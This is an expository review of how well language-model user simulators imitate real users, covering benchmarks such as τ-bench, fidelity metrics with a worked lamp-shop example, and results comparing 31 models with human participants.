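# Whether stronger instruction-tuned language models simulate human users more faithfully

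## What a simulated user is

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. Almost every recent one runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Companies and researchers use simulators because real people cost money, take time, and will not repeat a request dozens of times to test whether the system answers consistently. Simulators are only useful if they behave roughly as real users do. Researchers disagree about whether better language models imitate people more faithfully.

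### The basic loop

A simulator takes a goal, such as "get a refund for the lamp", and the conversation so far, and writes the next user message. The AI system replies, and the simulator uses the updated conversation to write another message. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), this repeats until the simulator outputs a termination signal or the conversation reaches a maximum length.

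Ending a conversation realistically is harder than it looks. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, list it as one of a simulator's three jobs, along with opening the conversation and following up, and they point out that people typically leave a chat without giving any feedback. The simulator therefore has to pick a plausible moment to leave, without announcing that its goal is complete.

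Naous and colleagues settled on giving the simulated user a goal that summarizes what the person is after at a high level, leaving the details and wording to the model. They found that a developer cannot steer the simulator toward the task under study without a goal, and that the simulator just repeats the goal if it contains every detail.

The language model inside a simulated user can be a *base model* or an *instruction-tuned* (or post-trained) model. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, using an enormous quantity of it. That text contains the words of all sorts of people, so a base model can continue a legal brief, a forum rant or a misspelled plea to a help desk, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions and be a helpful assistant. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people have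 used. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, describe the two stages as learning to simulate many characters and then bringing out one of them, the Assistant.

Most simulators are instruction-tuned models given a prompt such as "you are a user chatting with an AI assistant". These *prompted simulators* are popular because they need no training. The alternative is a *trained simulator*, for which developers use records of real users to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Naous and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They trained their model to write each user message instead of the assistant's reply, given the user's goal and the conversation so far.

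### What people use them for

The most visible use of simulated users is testing *agents*, AI systems that serve a user by taking actions as well as talking (those that only talk are assistants). Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, cite such tests in customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction. They also note that some simulators both write the user's messages and rate the agent afterwards, as a customer filling in a survey would.

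One such test is *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), which has 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 at a simulated airline. In one airline task, the simulator's instructions describe a concise customer who wants to move her latest booking from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the same day, and would accept a cancellation and a new booking if a change is impossible. The agent never sees these instructions. It has the airline's policy, which forbids changes to basic economy tickets but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and software tools for reading and altering the airline's database.

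The customer asks for the change. The agent looks up the reservation, finds a basic economy ticket less than a day old, and explains that it cannot change the flight but can cancel it. The customer agrees and the agent cancels. Like a real customer, the simulator receives only the chat messages, not the database calls. When the simulator writes a stop marker, the conversation ends and an ordinary program compares the final database with the one correct end state. The program also checks that the agent's messages contained any facts the customer needed, such as the size of a refund. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

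This grading works because Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that each task has exactly one right outcome. If a customer's preferred payment method were missing, the simulator might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the final databases would differ even if the agent made no mistakes. So they ran trials, looked for ambiguity and rewrote the instructions until they found none. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it produces simulated customers who know exactly what they want, which not all real customers do.

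The simulator also affects a second measurement. Yao and colleagues report how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the test, passed about 61% of single attempts in the shop, but its chance of passing eight out of eight was below 25%. The task and database stay fixed across attempts, so the variation comes from how the two models word their messages. A simulated customer who phrases the request almost identically each time would probably make an agent look more consistent than it would be with real customers.

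Developers have checked whether these simulated customers follow their instructions. Yao and colleagues read failed airline conversations and attributed 2 to 4% of the failures to the simulator, depending on the simulation method. In *τ²-Bench*, the successor test, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) report an error rate of 40% for the retail simulator, with critical errors at 12%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which are shares of failed conversations only. Barres and colleagues reduced the error rate to 16% in a new telecom setting, partly by giving the simulated customer a mock phone whose settings it could check and change, which left it less room to make things up. But a simulator could make no errors of this kind and still not talk like a real customer.

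Developers also use simulators to train assistants. The assistant converses with simulated users, a scoring rule rewards the conversations that go well, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to earn more reward. This takes far more conversations than most developers can collect from people. Mehri and colleagues warn that if the simulator covers only a narrow range of users, an assistant trained with it may struggle with everyone else.

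In the third use, which may not involve a conversation, a model receives a survey question, often with a description of a person, and gives the answer that person might give. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reported that a company whose clients question simulated consumers instead of real ones was valued at $2 billion. Pollsters have been less enthusiastic. Smith (2026), writing for the Pew Research Center in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded that such surveys estimate public opinion poorly.

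### Fluency and representativeness

Yao and colleagues describe their simulated customers' messages as "open-ended and natural-sounding". This is a claim about *fluency*, meaning that a person could plausibly have written each message, read alone. It doesn't establish *representativeness*, which is whether the messages together look like what real customers send. An invented example shows how much the two can differ.

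Suppose half of a shop's customers open a conversation about returning a lamp with a terse fragment, such as "lamp refund". Another 30% make a partial request, such as "I want to return a lamp I bought last week". The remaining 20% write a full, polite request with a greeting, the order number, the reason for the return and the preferred form of refund. The shop then builds a simulator. None of the simulated customers open with a fragment, 10% make a partial request, and 90% write a full, polite one.

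The messages from this simulator badly misrepresent the mix of real customers, because the most common kind of customer is missing and a minority dominates. Inspecting the messages one at a time would not reveal this, since each could have come from a real customer.

How much this skews the test depends on whether the agent handles the groups differently, which it very likely does, since it has to ask questions when it gets a fragment. If it succeeds with 90% of full requests, 70% of partial ones and 50% of fragments, real customers would get their refund 64% of the time, but simulated customers would get it 88% of the time. The shop would then launch the agent with too much confidence.

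A simulator can fail by leaving out behaviour that real users show or by producing behaviour that they rarely show. Mehri and colleagues treat these as separate faults, and one simulator can have both.

The shop could force its simulator to open with fragments exactly half the time, which would give it *marginal fidelity*, a match in overall rates. But suppose the agent then looks up the wrong order. A real customer who opened with "lamp refund" might answer "no", repeat the same two words, or leave. If the simulated customer apologises for the confusion and supplies the order number, the simulator lacks *conditional fidelity*, a match in how behaviour depends on the situation. Conditional fidelity may be more important for testing agents, because the test is supposed to expose their mistakes.

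### From rules to prompts, and the first doubts

User simulation is older than the language models now used for it. *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2023) describes an early version from 1997 that chose each user action from the system's last action alone, so the simulated user had no lasting goal. Rule-based simulators added one. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) gave the user a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer and getting its name, address and phone number. It also gave the user a stack of things still to say, with "bye" at the bottom. If the system offered a wine bar, a correction went on top of the stack. The user left when only "bye" remained, so the simulator needed no separate rule for when to stop. This simulator used abstract acts like "inform"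 and "request", with parameters set by hand. It was not a realistic imitation of a person, but it was good enough to train a system that then gave 40 human testers a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations. Neural networks trained on recorded dialogues came next, followed by prompted language models, which needed neither rules nor recordings and wrote fluent sentences.

People's survey answers shift in predictable ways with the wording of the questions. For instance, people lean toward agreeing when a question begins "Wouldn't you agree". *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023; published in 2024) tested whether nine models shift in the same ways, using 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions. No model reproduced all five of the human biases tested, and every model changed its answers in response to typos and scrambled letters, which are known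 not to sway people. A model whose answers resemble the public's on the original questions could therefore differ from the public when those questions are reworded.

In *Real or Robotic?* (2024), Ivey, Kumar and colleagues showed nine models the user's first message and the chatbot's reply from 2,000 English WildChat conversations, and asked for the user's next message. They compared each prediction with the real user's message on 21 measures of style, vocabulary, grammar and meaning. The match was weak. It was also weak for human annotators, who did better than the models only on grammar, because it is hard to predict what a particular stranger will type next. The models continued the conversation between 87% and 99% of the time, and did worse than chance at predicting whether the real user had left, while the annotators did better than chance.

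All of these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so an obvious reply to both studies is to wait for better ones.

### What the question is

Whether that reply works depends on what "better" means, and researchers have used several definitions. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets of human answers and choices, compares models by number of parameters and by scores on a difficult knowledge exam. Zhou and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. These measures tend to rise together, but a small recent model can outscore a large older one on an exam, and voters may like a model because its answers are polite.

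The meaning of "faithful" varies even more. It can describe a single message, as when Naous and colleagues run simulated messages through an AI-text detector. It can describe a population, as in SimBench, where the target is the share of a group that chose each answer. It can also describe a reaction, as when Zhou and colleagues measure, among other things, what a simulated customer does after the agent makes a mistake. A model that improves on one of these does not necessarily improve on the others.

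Population studies can use a model in two ways. The model can answer as one person at a time, many times over, so that the samples show the spread of opinion. It can also estimate the spread directly, for example by stating that 60% of the group would say yes. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call the first *emulation* and the second *estimation*. Simulating a customer requires emulation, because the agent has to interact with an individual.

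Researchers hold three views on whether stronger models simulate users more faithfully. The first is that greater general capability does not reliably make simulated users more faithful. Zhou and colleagues hold this view after replacing τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 real people. The second, based mainly on SimBench, is that fidelity grows with scale, so today's shortfall should shrink as models improve. The third is that assistant training is itself the obstacle, because it makes a model write and act less like a user. Naous and colleagues put this most sharply when they concluded that "better assistants yield worse simulators".

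## How fidelity to real users is measured

These views rest partly on different measures of fidelity, which are easier to compare using the invented lamp shop. Its real customers open with a fragment 50% of the time, a partial request 30% of the time and a full request 20% of the time. Its simulated customers never open with a fragment; they open with a partial request 10% of the time and a full request 90% of the time.

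### Predicting real messages

One approach is to check how well a model predicts what real users typed. Naous and colleagues give the model the user's goal and the real conversation so far, then record the probability it assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's actual message. The standard summary of these probabilities is *perplexity*:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

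Here N is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the i-th token. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. On 17,943 WildChat conversations held out from training, the trained simulator UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.33, compared with 21.40 for Llama3-8b-Instruct, a prompted model of the same size. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, their perplexities were 7.42 and 36.29, respectively.

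These are large differences, but the model never has to write anything in this test. It predicts each message from the real conversation so far, so its own odd messages can't send the exchange off course. Fidelity also depends on how a developer samples from the model, since even a model with excellent perplexity would send the same opening to every shop if the developer always took its most probable message. Because perplexity is calculated only from real messages, it rises sharply when a model gives a real message almost no probability, but hardly at all when the model occasionally produces something no user would type.

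Perplexity is also hard to measure for closed models, because it requires the model's probability for every token of text written by someone else, and companies rarely provide those probabilities. Naous and colleagues report perplexity only for models with downloadable weights, although they test GPT-4o in other ways.

The other measures cover some of what perplexity misses. One measures variety by comparing the vocabulary of 2,000 opening messages. Real users and UserLM-8b both score about 94%, and GPT-4o scores 74%. Another checks whether the simulator stops where the real user stopped. Its score is F1 = 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of the simulator's endings that were correct and r is the share of real endings it correctly identified.

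### Comparing distributions

The most direct way to measure representativeness is to sort behaviour into categories and compare the shares. Call the real shares P and the simulated shares Q. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences:

TVD(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

For the lamp shop, this is ½(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.70, so the shop would have to change 70% of its simulated openings to match the real mix. The measure ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

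SimBench converts this distance into a score by comparing the model with a know-nothing guess U that gives every option an equal share:

S = 100(1 − TVD(P,Q) / TVD(P,U))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and the equal-shares guess scores 0. The lamp shop's real mix is only 0.167 from equal shares, so its simulator scores 100(1 − 0.70/0.167) = −320, much worse than assuming a third of each kind. The score is this low partly because the real customers are fairly evenly split. If 98% of them had behaved the same way, the same TVD would have scored about −8. If they had been split exactly evenly, the formula would have divided by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance from equal shares across the whole dataset instead of the distance for each question.

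For base models, Q is the probability the model assigns to each answer option. For instruction-tuned models, which are the ones most people use, Q is the set of percentages the model gives when asked, because this method gave better predictions. S therefore measures how well instruction-tuned models estimate the distribution of people's answers, rather than how well they emulate people answering.

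TVD gives the size of a mismatch without showing what kind it is. Mehri and colleagues separate missed behaviour from invented behaviour with two versions of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

Forward KL = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / Q(c) )

Backward KL = Σ Q(c) log( Q(c) / P(c) )

Forward KL is large when real users often do something that simulated users rarely do, and backward KL is large when the reverse is true. The lamp shop's backward KL is about 1.24 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), mostly because the simulated customers send so many full, polite requests. Its forward KL is infinite because half the real customers send fragments and none of the simulated ones do.

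Researchers avoid the infinity by *smoothing*, which means adding a small amount to every category, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. Suppose the shop has records of 100 real and 100 simulated customers. Adding a third to each category's count gives a forward KL of about 2.5, while adding a third to each category's share and then rescaling gives about 0.28.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JS) needs no smoothing. It compares both distributions with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

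JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It runs from 0 to about 0.69 nats, and the lamp shop scores about 0.32. The drawback is that it again combines missed and invented behaviour in one number.

Mehri and colleagues report all three divergences, with smoothing for the KL figures. For GPT-5.4 on coding conversations, the forward KL is 0.261, the backward KL is 0.265 and the JS is 0.248. Without smoothing, JS can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL figures, which here is about 0.13. The reported JS is well above that, so the smoothing seems to be heavy, and their KL figures are safer to use for comparing simulators with each other than as absolute values.

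### Turning conversations into categories

Survey answers come in categories already, but conversations don't. Mehri and colleagues start with 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and have each simulator pursue the same goals with a fixed assistant. A language model then describes the user's behaviour in every conversation under six headings:

- how the user makes requests
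- how the user responds to the assistant
- what background the user provides, and when
- communication style
- two standard schemes for labelling what each message does, such as informing or requesting

An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. The k-means clustering algorithm then sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups. P is the share of all real conversations that fall in each group, and Q is the same share for simulated conversations.

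To check whether the 500 groups were meaningful, the researchers showed 15 annotators 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another, and asked which was the odd one out. The annotators were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The ranking of simulators barely changed when the researchers used between 50 and 2,000 groups or tried two other clustering methods. It changed somewhat more with different embedding models.

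This is good evidence that the groups contain similar descriptions, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because the annotators compared only the descriptions, not the conversations behind them. If the model leaves sarcasm out of its descriptions, for example, sarcasm will be missing from every later step.

The result also depends heavily on the descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations, or just the user's messages, all the simulators looked close to real users. They attribute this to shared vocabulary and subject matter, which is plausible because a real and a simulated conversation about the same sorting bug will contain many of the same words. A divergence of 0.25 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the procedure that produced it.

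The method's main omission is conditional fidelity. Some of the descriptions cover how users respond to the assistant, but the final comparison is between overall shares. If a simulator made equal numbers of impatient users patient and patient users impatient, the shares could stay the same.

### Counting features

Zhou and colleagues count specific things instead, using word lists and text patterns. A message is short if it has three words or fewer, and polite if it contains a marker such as "please" or "thanks". They compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H using the *Sørensen–Dice coefficient*:

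Dice = 100 × 2 min(M,H) / (M + H)

When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's messages. Its score for that feature is 100 × 2(1.0)/(1.0 + 29.0), or about 6.7 out of 100. For politeness, the figures were 49.0% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people, which gives a score of about 48.

The coefficient depends on the ratio between the two rates, so a small difference in rare behaviour can lower it a lot. In a comparison on 50 tasks, people asked the agent to clarify something in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did. The coefficient for this behaviour is 0, the same as if people had asked in every message.

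The researchers average the features into four scores, for communication style (D1), the pattern in which users give information (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). Two further parts complete their *User-Sim Index* (USI):

USI = ( D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval ) / 6

ECE is a calibration error, explained below with the other outcome measures. Eval is 100(1 − MAE), where MAE is the average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the simulator's ratings of the agent and people's ratings. The USI gives its six parts equal weight, so a high overall score can hide a serious failure in one part. For example, GPT-4o has a USI of 71.2 despite scoring 31.5 on communication style.

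A more basic problem is that nearly all the features are averages. Suppose 30% of real customers send only short messages and the rest never send one. The shop then simulates one customer who sends ten messages, three of them short, and copies that customer a thousand times. Both groups have a rate of 30%, so the Dice score is a perfect 100, even though the simulated users are all identical and resemble no real customer. The copies could also match real customers on average message length, politeness, and even how much a user's messages vary in length, since the index averages that too. Only two features, which record whether something happens anywhere in a conversation, would probably expose the copies.

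Word matching also makes mistakes. For example, "I'd like the red one instead" contains a marker for changing strategy, even if the customer hasn't changed anything. The error-reaction score (D4) counts frustration, accusations and changes of plan across all of a user's messages, without checking that the agent has just made an error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this measures how common such behaviour is, not what triggers it, so D4 is another test of marginal fidelity.

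### Telling real from simulated

A researcher can also train a classifier on real and simulated messages, without choosing features in advance, and see how well it separates new ones. The usual score is the *AUC*, the probability that the classifier rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In the lamp shop, a classifier that used only the type of opening could reach an AUC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 85% on equal numbers of real and simulated customers.

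Classifiers pick up differences that averages hide. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, simulated people using a conversational search system. The real messages averaged 12.8 words and the default simulator's averaged 37.5. Showing the simulator examples of terse real messages brought its average down to 12.3, which looks like success. But a classifier still separated the two with an AUC of 0.94. After the researchers trained a simulator's weights on real messages, the AUC fell to 0.45. (The "real" messages came from the organisers of a research competition, so they may not be typical of people searching for something they need.)

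A high AUC does not show whether the difference between simulated and real users matters, though. In the 50-task comparison by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, playing a customer, put a dash in 59% of its messages, while people did so in 1.7% of theirs. A classifier could do very well using dashes alone, even though they probably don't affect how a refund agent responds.

The result also depends on the classifier and its training data. In *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of shopping conversations, a classifier that had learned from a trained simulator identified a prompted simulator's conversations with 98% accuracy. But after learning from the prompted simulator, the classifier recognised only about 4% of the trained simulator's conversations. A low detection rate can therefore mean that the simulator is realistic, or just that its faults differ from those in the classifier's training data.

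A high score can be misleading if it comes from something trivial, such as a difference in how the two sets of files were formatted. *SimEval-IR* (2026) includes two checks for search simulators, one using a classifier that sees only the metadata and the other using shuffled labels. Both checks scored close to chance or below it, so the main classifier's scores of up to 0.896 reflected actual behaviour.

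Naous and colleagues' test with an AI-text detector leaves out very short messages such as "Lamp refund." Detectors need a reasonable amount of text, so the researchers tested only opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens.

Some studies ask people to tell real users from simulated ones. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real and a simulated dialogue for the same user profile and tried to pick the human one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time when the user was played by a 7-billion-parameter model trained to simulate users. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators made 312 such choices about coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, is consistent with chance but also with a modest ability to spot the simulator.

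A score far below chance also suggests that annotators notice a difference between the simulator and a real user. In the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, three annotators correctly identified the human in 28 to 30 of 30 trials against the default simulator, and in 4 to 11 of 30 against the trained one. The researchers conclude that people cannot tell the trained simulator from a real user, but someone guessing at random would get 4 or fewer of 30 right only about once in 30,000 attempts. At least one annotator evidently noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. *SimulatorArena* (2025), by Dou, Galley and colleagues, uses a better rule, which treats 50% as ideal and a clear departure in either direction as a sign of a noticeable difference.

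Human guessing is also limited because annotators see only one conversation or pair at a time. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small models on support chats from a telecom company. When 16 volunteers compared conversations, they rated the best model's almost exactly as realistic as real ones, but a classifier told the two apart with 97.7% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the conversations could be plausible individually but not statistically representative as a set. The test is a little unfair to the simulated customer, because the classifier also read the support agent's half of each conversation, which the same model wrote. When the classifier judged only customer messages in real conversations, its accuracy for the same model fell to 77.9%.

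### Comparing outcomes

A developer who wants to test an agent may not care about any of this, provided that the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with real ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measure this with a version of *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort tasks into difficulty levels, find the gap between the two success rates at each level, and average the gaps:

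ECE = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at level i and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The researchers took 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels. They set the levels by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o playing the customer. People in four countries then played the customer.

For American participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Because the simulated rate was too low on the first group of tasks and too high on the second, the errors largely cancel in the overall success rates, which were 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with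 people. Comparing only the overall rates would make the simulator seem reasonably accurate.

Some of the 15.1 points probably come from how the researchers set the levels. An agent that fails a task five times out of five may have been unlucky, and even a new batch of simulated conversations would produce some successes. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by setting each task's difficulty from the agent's average success across all their simulators.

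The lamp shop's agent succeeds with 64% of real customers and 88% of simulated ones, an error of 24 points if all the tasks are equally hard. If the shop built another simulator whose customers all made partial requests, it would be just as unrepresentative, with a TVD of 0.70 again, but the agent would succeed 70% of the time and the error would be only 6 points. The shop could even get the error down to zero by making its original, overly polite customers occasionally give a wrong order number. Good calibration therefore shows only that the simulated success rate is right for this agent on these tasks. The customers may still be unrealistic, and a different agent might get a very different error.

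Some researchers judge a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it serves real people, which takes longer and costs more.

### Asking a model for a rating

A much cheaper method is to have a language model read the conversations and rate how realistic the user seems. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tried this on their own simulator and on human-written dialogues. GPT-4o-mini rated the user's side of each dialogue on seven qualities, including realism, relevance and whether the user's messages helped reach the goal. The simulated users scored 0.851 overall, higher than the 0.772 for the human-written reference dialogues. The human-written score had been 0.737 before the researchers removed 54 one-line items. For realism alone, the simulated users scored 0.766 and the human-written dialogues 0.610.

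Gholami and colleagues don't believe the simulated users were more realistic than people, despite their higher scores. They point out that the simulated dialogues usually had more turns and follow-up questions, which the rating instructions rewarded, and that the simulated users were more cooperative and wordy, which the judge rated as fluency. The human-written and simulated dialogues scored about the same on clarity and awareness of context, the two qualities least sensitive to length. The comparison is also flawed because the assistant and tools differed between the two sets, and because the human dialogues came from a benchmark, so some read more like test items than requests for help.

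The researchers also found that vagueness helps a simulated user's ratings, since a user who never mentions a particular order can't get the order wrong. As a simulated user, GPT-4o-mini mentioned nothing concrete, such as a name or an identifier, in 43.1% of its messages, compared with 19.3% for Qwen3-32B, yet the two got nearly equal ratings.

Veyret and colleagues found much the same result with a cleaner set of human conversations, taken from real support chats. Their judge, also GPT-4o-mini, scored real customers 4.52 for coherence and customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini 4.98, but the human volunteers ranked those simulated customers as the least realistic. Because the same model judged the conversations and played the customers, its scores may have favoured its own style.

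Rating similarity to real messages instead of general quality doesn't fully solve the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses two tests from *SimulatorArena*, in which a model judge rates writing style from 1 to 5 and guesses whether a user is real or simulated. Claude Opus 5 got a higher style rating than MIMESIS-9B, a smaller model trained as a simulator (3.92 against 3.70), but the judge found MIMESIS-9B harder to tell from a person. Such ratings might help catch a simulator that contradicts itself or forgets its goal. They are close to worthless as evidence that a simulator represents real users unless the researcher shows that real users score higher.

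### Comparing people with people

Each of these scores needs a baseline that compares two groups of real users, because even they never match perfectly. Suppose the lamp shop takes two random samples of 100 real customers. Their TVD will average about 0.08 by chance, which gives a score of roughly 50 on the SimBench formula, even though both samples come from the same customer base. SimBench limits this problem by using datasets with many participants, but a shop with a few hundred chat logs can't.

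Mehri and colleagues build their baseline by matching each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between these two sets is 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, so GPT-5.4's 0.248 on coding is about nine times what ordinary differences between people would produce. This baseline is a much more informative reference point than the maximum possible JS divergence of 0.69.

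Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people complete the same 165 tasks. The groups score a USI of 92.7 when compared with one another, so a simulator that scores in the seventies is about 20 points short of human agreement, not 30, as it would be against a perfect 100. This baseline matters even more for the individual parts of the index. GPT-4o has almost no room to improve on calibration, where its error is 0.096 and the human groups' is 0.081, but on communication style it scores 31.5 against 87.4 for people.

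Perplexity has no such baseline because nobody knows how predictable users' messages are in principle. We therefore can't tell how far UserLM-8b's perplexity of 4.33 is from the lowest achievable.

A baseline's quality also depends on its participants. Those in the study by Zhou and colleagues lived in the United States and were paid to play customers, so 92.7 measures how closely groups of role-players agree. Someone who has actually lost a booking may be less patient than they were.

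## The view that stronger models are not more faithful users

Zhou and colleagues write that higher general capability "does not necessarily yield more faithful user simulation". Mehri and colleagues similarly write that model size alone is "insufficient to close the gap with real users". Both statements are compatible with the possibility that stronger models may be better on average. But if both are right, a developer can't assume that replacing a simulator with a newer, stronger model makes a test more realistic.

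Even before looking at any data, there is good reason to suspect that stronger models are not more faithful users. Models rank higher when they give correct, clear and complete answers, and real users' messages are often none of these. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *OdysSim* that the usual evaluations reward completing tasks and following instructions, and leave realistic behaviour largely unspecified. A model could therefore improve at everything developers measure without getting better at writing terse messages like "lamp refund". It could also get better at this as a side effect, since a stronger model presumably knows more about how people type.

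### People in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, and collected three conversations per task, 495 in total. A side panel showed each participant the customer's instructions, including the character to play. The participant typed to the agent one message at a time, entered a stop command when the job seemed done, and then answered a survey about the agent. GPT-5 screened the conversations, and the researchers kept only those in which the participant had apparently made a reasonable effort.

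Then 31 models played the same customers, three times each. Eighteen were proprietary, nine had downloadable weights, and four were specialised for imitating users or human conversation. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so systematic differences between conversations should come from whoever played the customer.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator on the User-Sim Index (USI), with a score of 76.0. Groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model from early 2025, came second with 74.7. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's strongest model when it came out, scored 59.2, the lowest of the 27 general-purpose models. Qwen2.5-7B, small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 69.5, higher than all six Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

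The researchers also plotted the USI against Chatbot Arena ratings. A higher rating did not reliably go with a higher USI, although within OpenAI's GPT series it did. The scores of the 18 proprietary models, roughly in order of release, show the same pattern:

| OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo: 62.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 74.7 | Claude 3 Haiku: 61.8 |
| GPT-4o: 71.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 61.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 66.0 |
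| GPT-4o-mini: 72.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 69.6 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 60.3 |
| GPT-5: 72.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 67.6 | Claude Sonnet 4: 62.0 |
| GPT-5-mini: 71.5 | Gemini 3 Flash: 62.4 | Claude Opus 4: 59.2 |
| GPT-5.1: 73.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 61.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 63.2 |

The GPT series is an exception, but most of its improvement came early. The series gained 11.4 points in all, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was already 10 points above GPT-3.5-turbo. Every GPT model since GPT-4o falls within 2.3 points of the others, and a model's score moves by about a point depending on which group of people it's compared with. More than a third of the early jump came from calibration. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the simulated customer, the agent's success rates were about 34 points away from its success rates with people, compared with 12 points for GPT-4o-mini. This is weak evidence, but it fits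 the idea that a simulator needs enough ability to follow the customer's instructions and that further ability adds little.

For Google's models, by contrast, the USI fell by 13 points between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, entirely because of behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower on all four behavioural measures, and by far the largest drop, from 76.9 to 45.3, was in reactions to errors. It was slightly better calibrated than the older model, and its ratings of the agent were slightly closer to people's.

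That is also the least trustworthy of the four scores, because it isn't tied to actual errors by the agent. The pattern as a whole doesn't depend on it, though. On the average of the other five parts of the index, Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 74.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 65.0. Claude Opus 4 is still last among the general-purpose models. Llama 4 Maverick replaces DeepSeek-V3.1 at the top, and the small upward drift among the later GPT models disappears.

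The choice of agent doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. Gemini 2.0 Flash still ranked first and GPT-3.5-turbo still ranked last. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini swapped places. But they had no human conversations with the new agent, so they compared these simulators with people who had talked to GPT-5.2.

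### What the simulated customers did differently

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant types a name and five digits. When the agent can't find the account, the participant tries a username and the same five digits, and later answers a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, finishes in three turns, compared with the participant's eight. It greets the agent, answers in full sentences and says it doesn't remember the order number. While confirming the return, it names its preferred refund method and thanks the agent.

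This is typical of the wider results. GPT-4o almost never sent a message of three words or fewer, and it was about three times as likely as people to be polite. Simulators also tended to include more detail. By a rough pattern-matching count, people averaged 2.6 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, while one of the specialised models averaged 4.8.

GPT-4o also hedged too much. It expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear. In a luggage exchange where the participant simply gave a name and ZIP code, GPT-4o wrote a message asking whether it was cursed with bad luck. That is a very inaccurate picture of how customers behave, though a reader might well find the message lively and human.

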